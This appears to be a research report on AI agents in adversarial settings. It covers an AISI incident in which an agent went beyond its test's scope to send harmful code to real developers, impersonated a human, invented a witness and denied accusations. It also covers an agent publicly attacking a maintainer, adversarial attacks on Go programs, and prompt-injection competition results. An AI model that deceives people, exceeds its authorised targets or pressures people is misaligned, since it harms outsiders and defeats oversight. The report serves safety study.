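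AISI was slower to notice the problem. The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, and AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had this lack of monitoring in common.

In another run, GitHub suspended an account the agents were using, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human. Mythos 5 never found the flag in any run where it misbehaved, and Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists running out of tokens among the reasons.

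AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being vigilant. No technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent. In this case, Demir found the code by chance and wavered when two accounts argued with him. When someone tested the code in isolation, the agent briefly gained control inside the test container. It got no further and took no credentials, but the same test on an unprotected computer could have exposed the tester's files and accounts. AISI could not establish whether the developers had opened the files the agent sent them.

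However, although the agent came close to doing harm, it was nowhere near completing its task. It had mistakenly targeted a project with no connection to the range, so the maintainer's approval would have brought it no closer to the flag.

The agents' code did run in some places where no person had to approve it first. In another Mythos 5 run, an automated GitHub service executed the agent's code in at least 53 isolated containers, though AISI found no sign that it escaped them. In a separate test by Anthropic, Gooding reports, Mythos 5 published a harmful package directly to a public software library. The package ran on 15 real systems and stole credentials from a security company's automated scanner before the library removed it. These attacks differed in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest that requiring a person's approval made a real difference.

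### Deceiving someone who is already suspicious

Before Demir's warning, the agent only needed the maintainer to accept what looked like a routine fix. Afterwards, it had to persuade people not to believe a specific accusation that they could check themselves. Its denials and invented witness made Demir begin to doubt himself, but he could still see what the code did when he ran it.

One student's reaction is weak evidence for any general claim about how well AI can deceive suspicious people. Demir knew how to test dangerous code safely, and many people would not. He may also have overstated or understated his doubts in his later account. The best reading is probably that an agent can weaken a justified suspicion and that an easy independent test can restore it.

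Running one program would not settle many disputes with an AI system, such as whether an agent is hiding its plans. On the other hand, Demir thought he was dealing with people and had no easy way to tell on GitHub that both accounts had the same owner. Defenders who knew they were facing an AI system could give less weight to agreement between unknown accounts and insist on speaking to colleagues they recognised.

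Agents can also respond to a refusal with open pressure. Anthropic describes a real-world incident in which an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun proposed code to matplotlib, a charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Whether the agent thought the people were real

AISI's first report called the evidence on this mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one passage of reasoning in which the agent judged it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

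This uncertainty matters more for judging the agent's willingness to harm people than for judging its skill. Demir and the maintainer were real people reacting to the agent, whatever it believed about them. But an agent that thinks it is tricking characters in a game might refuse to trick people it knows are real. It might also take more care over its story if it knew that real people could report it.

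Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the harmful change, removed misleading statements that the developers were simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real outsider and not a permitted target. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary, while another AI model simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

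With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for most of its answers to describe the attack as out of scope and harmful to real people. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A sincere mistake about who was real therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour. Mythos 5's reasons for calling the developer simulated were also poor. It often cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and the model reached that conclusion more often as its attack went on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect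 that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but say their evidence is indirect. Anthropic looked for the origin of similar reasoning in another Mythos 5 incident and could not identify a single root cause.

Such reasoning could also make the agent harder to catch, even for a monitor that reads the reasoning, as OpenAI's now does. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. An agent that has convinced itself that its target is acceptable to attack may mislead a monitor without trying to.

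The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell put more of the blame on the people who set up such tests, telling Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." This criticism is fair for a hacking test with open internet access and a faulty prompt, but it is less convincing for the runs in which Mythos 5 had a clear statement that its target was real and out of scope.

### The same behaviour in other models

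Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model that had already failed for hours could attack an outsider. They recorded how often it tried to deliver harmful code and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
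| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The incident was therefore not a fluke, although Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might deliver one. Even small obstacles, such as the checks involved in opening an account, sometimes stopped Mythos 5 from attacking.

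The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are less reassuring than they look, because those models more often raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

These simulations also cannot show how well any of the models would persuade a sceptical person, because an AI model played everyone they met. The July incident does bear on that question, but it is only a single case. AISI and Anthropic have both published analyses of it. AISI has also arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which METR does not appear to have published yet.

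## Strategy games against human players: StarCraft, Dota, poker and Diplomacy

The agent in AISI's test argued with only a handful of people. Strategy games provide far more evidence, because AI systems have played thousands of matches against people who wanted to win, including professionals with money at stake. Four systems built between 2018 and 2022 faced quite different kinds of opposition: DeepMind's AlphaStar in StarCraft II, OpenAI Five in Dota 2, Pluribus in poker and Meta's CICERO in Diplomacy. Each could play only its own game, but their records are still useful, particularly on whether people get better at beating a machine once they can study it.

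### StarCraft and Dota: hidden information in real time

In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies at the same time on a map they can only partly see. No strategy beats all the others, so an AI that trains only against its latest version can cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat opponents it has already mastered. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how AlphaStar's training avoided this. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Then, for 44 days, its main agents played themselves and earlier versions, concentrating on the opponents that beat them most often, while other agents trained specifically to find the main agents' weaknesses.

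StarCraft rewards quick play, so DeepMind restricted AlphaStar's speed. It could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and it took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also had to decide in advance when to look at the game again, so it could react late to surprises. In smaller training experiments, a looser limit on actions made the system worse, possibly because it then focused on fine control rather than varied strategy.

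Under these limits, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's public ladder. But it played under anonymous accounts, and its final version played only 30 games with each of StarCraft's three factions, so its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar's weaknesses over repeated games.

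Dota 2 is also a real-time game with a partly hidden map, but teams of five compete to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, or hero. OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network and learned by playing against itself, which OpenAI (2019) estimates gave it about 45,000 years of experience in ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it reacted to events in 167 to 267 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in laboratory tests. It also received all the visible information at once, while a human has to click around the map to find it. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

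In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost four of five games against professional teams and other top players. Team Secret, one of those teams, lost its first game in 17 minutes and then won the next two. From October 2018 to April 2019, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against professionals, including two against the world champions, OG. This improvement outweighed whatever professionals had learned about the 2018 version, and OpenAI attributes it to eight times as much training computation.

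### When the public could study OpenAI Five

Five days after the OG match, OpenAI let anyone play against the system online, partly to test its exploitability. Exploitability is how badly a player loses to the opponent best suited to beating it. A player can have an excellent average record and still be very exploitable. For example, specially designed opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs.

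Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five and won 42, or 0.6%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games, which Berner and colleagues counted as wins for OpenAI Five. Without those games, OpenAI Five still won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

The conditions favoured human learning. Players shared ideas on Reddit and Discord and could experiment and lose as often as they liked. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the system's learning, so only the humans could adapt.

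Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, and one team beat it ten times in a row. According to ONE Esports, that team avoided the large group fights that OpenAI Five relied on and instead attacked buildings in different parts of the map. Its players used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape or to attack and run. They also bought items that damage buildings, so they could destroy the central building quickly once it was exposed. A team with an even chance of winning each game would win a given set of ten games only about once in a thousand attempts, so these players had almost certainly found a real weakness.

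It is much less clear that people in general improved. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games. At the overall rate of human wins, a losing run that long would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that players were learning. Most of the winning teams never won twice in a row.

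Winning also took skill beyond knowing a trick. The first team to win, Alpha Red, was a professional team from Thailand. The 115 players who beat the machine had an average rating of 6,500, and OpenAI puts a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found the easy exploits that work against conventional game bots. That seems right for these four days, but four days is a short time for an effective strategy to spread. With another month against the same frozen system, many more strong teams might have learned to copy the ten-win team. OpenAI could also have used that month to train the machine against them.

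Brown and Sandholm (2019), who created Pluribus, report that as people gained experience, they learned to beat the Dota and StarCraft systems. They suggest this was partly because the training methods did not guarantee a strategy that opponents could not exploit. The StarCraft system was an early version of AlphaStar, not the one that later reached the top of the ladder.

### Poker against professionals who could take notes

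Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players hide their cards and can bluff. It learned by playing copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, the training program calculated how much better each alternative action would have done and made the better ones more likely. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

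During a real game, Pluribus also searches ahead for a better plan. It allows for opponents changing strategy later in the hand, so that it does not settle on a plan that works against only one style of play. Before acting, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give away its cards.

In two-player poker, this kind of training leads towards a Nash equilibrium strategy, which cannot lose on average. Training for six-player poker has no such guarantee, so professionals could have found a way to beat Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm gave them a reasonable opportunity. Five professionals at a time, from a group of 13, played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus over 12 days. Everyone kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could track how each opponent played, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus did not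 adapt its strategy to them.

After a correction that removes some of the luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet, here $100. Facebook AI puts the winnings at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. If Pluribus had no real advantage, it would do at least this well by chance about 3% of the time. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and they also lost on average.

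Pluribus is therefore fairly good evidence that a fixed strategy can withstand 12 days of study by experts. But the result does not rule out that the experts were catching up. Each half of the main experiment would have a standard error of about 35, so the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 50. If Pluribus's advantage had fallen between the halves by as much as its overall average, the drop would have been no bigger than the expected noise.

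Poker players take turns, so Brown and Sandholm did not need to limit Pluribus's speed. Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals, but playing quickly does not reduce the time an opponent has to think.

### Diplomacy and negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then submit moves that take effect simultaneously. Players need allies, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise.

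CICERO combined a language model with a planning system. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations and wrote messages that supported its own plans. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

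CICERO's performance is relevant to whether an AI system can persuade people who have reason to distrust it, because it did well against human players who knew that anyone might betray them. But Diplomacy players also have to trust somebody, and their doubts were about a rival's next move, not about whether the rival should be allowed to operate at all. The league's anonymity also made it hard for players to study CICERO from one game to the next, whereas the poker professionals could study Pluribus. Speed probably mattered little, since deciding sooner did not let a player move sooner.

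### Why these results carry over poorly

The four systems show that AI can handle hidden information, bluffing, negotiation and real-time pressure. But they learned to do so through specialised training that would be hard to reproduce for a conflict over control of an AI system. Berner and colleagues expect their method to work for any two-sided contest that researchers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Researchers might be able to simulate some parts of a real conflict at that scale, such as attacks on computer networks, but nobody can accurately simulate how governments, companies and the public would respond to an escaped AI system.

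The systems also depended on fixed rules, and modest changes could limit or weaken them. StarCraft's publisher replaced some of the ladder's maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's test. DeepMind did not retrain the system, so it played only on the four maps that had not been replaced. OpenAI tried to expand OpenAI Five's selection to 25 heroes, but the system did not learn the new ones fast enough to reach professional level in time. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a team of commentators and former professionals after choosing its own heroes, then lost the third when the audience chose its heroes.

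Real defenders can change much more than the map. Hugging Face's staff rebuilt machines and replaced credentials during the July intrusion, and OpenAI eventually stopped its research model from running. A losing Dota team cannot disconnect its opponent's computer or ask someone outside the game for help. The success of AI systems in games is therefore weak evidence that they could defeat people who can do these things.

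Some differences favour the AI, however. An escaped system would not have to obey AlphaStar's limits on speed. The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times could also test ideas without serious consequences, while defenders facing a dangerous system might have only one attempt and no chance to learn from repeated defeats.

### Language models playing each other

General-purpose language models have not had the specialised training that made these four systems strong, so their performance in games may be better evidence about current agents. But the main recent results come from games between AI models, which cannot show how the models would perform against people.

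Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, launched Game Arena in 2025 to compare models through games. Its first event was a knockout chess tournament between eight general-purpose models (Take Take Take, *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*). In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the group and try to talk their way out of suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both made by Google, then led all the rankings (The Decoder, *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*). A model at the top of the Werewolf ranking has outplayed other models, but it might still be poor at fooling people.

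Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three models as opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once. These are the win–loss records from the games between different models:

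| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won most of its games. The samples are small, though. If deadlines made no difference, swings as large as GPT-5.2's and Claude's would each still occur about 6% of the time. Payne also acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed from the rest in other ways.

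The models often deceived each other. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the nuclear stages it usually went further than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear attack on the nineteenth. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had a record of threatening more than it carried out. The simulation's random accidents then made the attack larger than GPT-5.2 had chosen. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, but it may have been reacting to the approaching deadline without any such plan.

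In either case, Gemini relied on its opponent's past behaviour and failed to anticipate a change. Human defenders could exploit that weakness by behaving predictably and then switching tactics. They could also make the same mistake about an AI system that had long been cooperative. Payne's games do not show how likely either outcome is, since no person played in them.

The models also never made a concession in 21 games, even when they were losing badly, although they had eight options for doing so, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Earlier work that Payne cites, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), did include people, but not as the models' opponents. It gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. The models responded much more aggressively than the experts and did not properly account for differences between opponents.

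## How weaker opponents beat superhuman Go programs

The people who played OpenAI Five had four days to look for weaknesses by hand. Go has had a more thorough test, because researchers trained a program solely to beat a much stronger one. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to surround territory and each other's stones. The best programs have been stronger than any human for years. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker won almost every game, although it played so badly that a novice could beat it.

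### Exploitability and average strength

A player's exploitability can be measured as the amount by which its most dangerous opponent does better than it would if both sides played perfectly:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

Here $\pi$ is the player's strategy, $\pi'$ is any opponent strategy, $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the opponent's average result, and $v$ is the opponent's result under perfect play. In a fair game where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, $v$ is one half.

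Suppose two imaginary players each meet four opponents equally often, with these chances of winning:

| | Professional | Strong amateur | Beginner | Specialist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 95% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Player B | 45% | 60% | 95% | 90% | 72.5% |

Player A has the better average, and without the specialist its lead is 98% to 67%. But the specialist beats A 95% of the time. If these four are the only possible opponents, A's exploitability is 95 minus 50, or 45 percentage points. B does worst against the professional, who wins 55% of the time, so B's exploitability is only 5 points. The specialist is not a strong player in general, since it loses to B 90% of the time.

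Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program exactly, because the game has about $10^{172}$ possible positions and nobody knows the best opponent. A trained attacker gives a lower bound on it.

### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

KataGo learned Go by playing itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and then searches ahead from the current position. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

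Wang and colleagues gave their attacker a similar design but trained it against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run the network on any position, but not to see its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An attacker that started out playing randomly would have lost every game to the full program and learned little, so they began with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved, and finally let KataGo search further ahead.

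The first attack the researchers found won almost on a technicality, by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got a much more serious attack. The attacker places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human would easily see the danger and escape, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and about a million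 games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. With 4,096 visits of search per move, it is much stronger than any human, while the attacker used only 600. More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence, since 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each one for a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

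### A strategy that people could copy

The attacker's success did not come from skill at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker also played over 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at a slight disadvantage in these games because it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have made much difference.

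Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, then learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on the server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat any opponent. The strategy may not require expert skill. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, relays a report that a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club amateur, had also used it successfully.

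Professionals and hobbyists had played and studied KataGo for years, apparently without finding this weakness. A program found it using a lot of computation, after which a person who understood the idea could exploit it unaided.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

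Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's repair and two defences of their own. They trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's retraining, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's retraining, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
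| Wu's retraining, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The new "gift" attack induces KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from making the recapture it needs. Wu added both attacks used against the December 2023 version to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, but a new attacker that built larger rings won more than half its games.

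Over the nine rounds, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to resist it. Each new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the last KataGo, although it trained with about a quarter as much computing. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The retraining therefore gave KataGo some protection, particularly against attackers with little computing.

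Wu had suggested that the ring attack might work because KataGo's network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, assesses the safety of a group by a local method that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of the best humans and beat professionals in two of three games, but the ring attack still worked. This suggests that the cause is self-play, in which a program only meets opponents with the same weakness, or something about neural networks more generally. A much deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines both types, which Tseng and colleagues call more robust but still vulnerable.

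Tseng and colleagues suggest that the balance favours attackers. That depends partly on who adapts last, which in these tests was always the attacker. Another round of retraining would probably have beaten the final attacker, as it had beaten all the earlier ones. Finding the attacks over the nine rounds also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. So a program that could keep learning would be much harder to beat than a frozen one, although each repair would leave it open to the next attack.

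### Newer results, and a match in July 2026

No later work appears to have fixed this weakness, and some newer experiments suggest that it isn't unique to Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of test in another two-player game, where a newly trained opponent learned to beat every frozen player more than half the time. These included players trained in a league of varied opponents, an approach similar to AlphaStar's. *GARIP* (2026) tests a form of self-play meant to make players harder to exploit, but only on small games, and in one of them the players trained by ordinary self-play were the hardest to exploit. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses two games small enough for a computer to check every move. In one, the self-play method that KataGo is based on failed badly until researchers added an extra training signal. These are small studies, and none measures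 how exploitable a modern general-purpose agent is.

People have also beaten KataGo by more conventional means. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against it 2–1, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. Shin lost the first game badly, then changed plan. Shin opened the second game with a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

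Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin's two-stone handicap was also worth about 17 points, so the result does not suggest that people have caught up in ordinary play. The best player in the world needed two stones to win, whereas Pelrine, an amateur with the right strategy, had beaten a KataGo bot while giving it a nine-stone handicap. The two faced different versions of the program, but the contrast shows that a program's average strength does little to predict its results against a specialist.

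### What this means for people opposing an AI system

An AI system that escaped human control could be far more capable than its opponents and still have a weakness they could exploit. The weakness would not show in its record of success, and the system might not notice it until too late, just as KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning stayed high until its stones were nearly lost. More time to think might not help it much. For its opponents, patience matters more than matching its general ability. Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to copy one of the attacks on the repaired KataGo, but only three to copy another.

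The original attacker had a million practice games, though. Defenders against an escaped system might get very few attempts, and each could warn the system or leave it with more access. KataGo also could not learn between games, change its goals or decline to play. An escaped system could do some of these things, so a trick that worked once might not work again.

Having a copy of the model could make up for some of this. A developer whose model escaped would probably still have its weights, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Defenders could then run the copy as often as they liked to look for weaknesses without alerting the real system. But they would still need a realistic simulation of the conflict, and the model might behave differently if it recognised the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues.

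Without a copy, defenders would have to practise on something similar, and the Go results are mixed on whether an attack learned that way works on a different system. The ring attacker won only 6% of games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. Those rates are remarkable for a beginner-level player but too low to rely on. Pelrine had more success with the same idea, and beat Leela Zero as well as KataGo. An attack that people understand may therefore be more useful against an unfamiliar system than one that only a program can carry out.

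Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, though image classifiers and language models also fail on inputs designed to fool them. The same method could also work against defenders who relied on a fixed AI model to watch for intruders. An escaped system that got a copy of that model could practise against it any number of times.

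## People attacking AI agents: public red-teaming and a shop run by a model

An agent built on a language model acts on what it reads in emails, web pages and files, which other people can write, whereas a Go program only has to deal with its opponent's moves. Anyone trying to stop an uncontrolled agent could therefore try to mislead it as well as shut it down. Evidence on how well this might work comes from public competitions and from a small shop that Anthropic let its models run. In both cases, people attacked agents that were working for somebody and had not escaped.

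### The hijacking competition

In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes to members of the public who could hijack AI agents. Participants used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding misleading instructions in material that an agent would read while doing an ordinary job for a user, such as sorting email or fixing code. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The research team included staff from AISI, from its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and from several companies whose models were tested.

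Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

Participants hijacked every model in some attempts. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest target. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports a similar overall rate for an earlier Gray Swan contest, about one violation per 25 chats.

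These rates understate what a persistent attacker can do. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a different Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate was well below that, so some situations seem to be much harder to exploit than others.

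Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, stresses that successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate. This doesn't show that people kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted slightly reworded versions of known attacks again.

The contest required the agent to hide its mistake from the user, but people trying to disrupt an uncontrolled agent wouldn't care whether it did. Without that requirement, the success rates are higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did in 1 to 3%. But participants could read the whole conversation before writing their instructions, and they knew exactly which action they wanted. Defenders would rarely know that much about what an escaped system was reading.

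### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5. Only 44 of the attacks had worked on Opus 4.5, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the asymmetry is very large.

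One template of misleading instructions, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so models from different companies share some weaknesses. But people who practised on a weak model would probably learn little about hijacking a robust one. They would do better to practise on a copy of the system they were facing, or on a model at least as hard to hijack.

### Does robustness track capability?

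CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that robustness did not consistently rise with capability. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's hijacking rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack. With only 13 models, that could easily be chance. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong link.

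Comparisons between individual models are more informative, and they suggest that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet people hijacked Gemini nearly twice as often as Kimi. Within the Claude family, the larger models were harder to hijack. In the reruns, 45% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

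In *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. They worked more often on OpenAI's GPT-5 (26.3%) than on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). One possible reason is that a weak model sometimes attempts the planted instruction but fails to complete it. If so, a low hijacking rate is a poor sign of good judgement.

### Resistance in 2026

Gray Swan kept repeating the competition until at least August 2026, and by November it was running a larger public bounty on agents in the form companies deploy, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models to train against,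 so resistance to those attacks may not extend to new ones.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with AI attackers. Sixteen agents in eight teams shared notes and made as many as 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. They had to get the target to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. Using a harmless action separates the target's ability to ignore an outsider's instructions from its reluctance to do harm. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.

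| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
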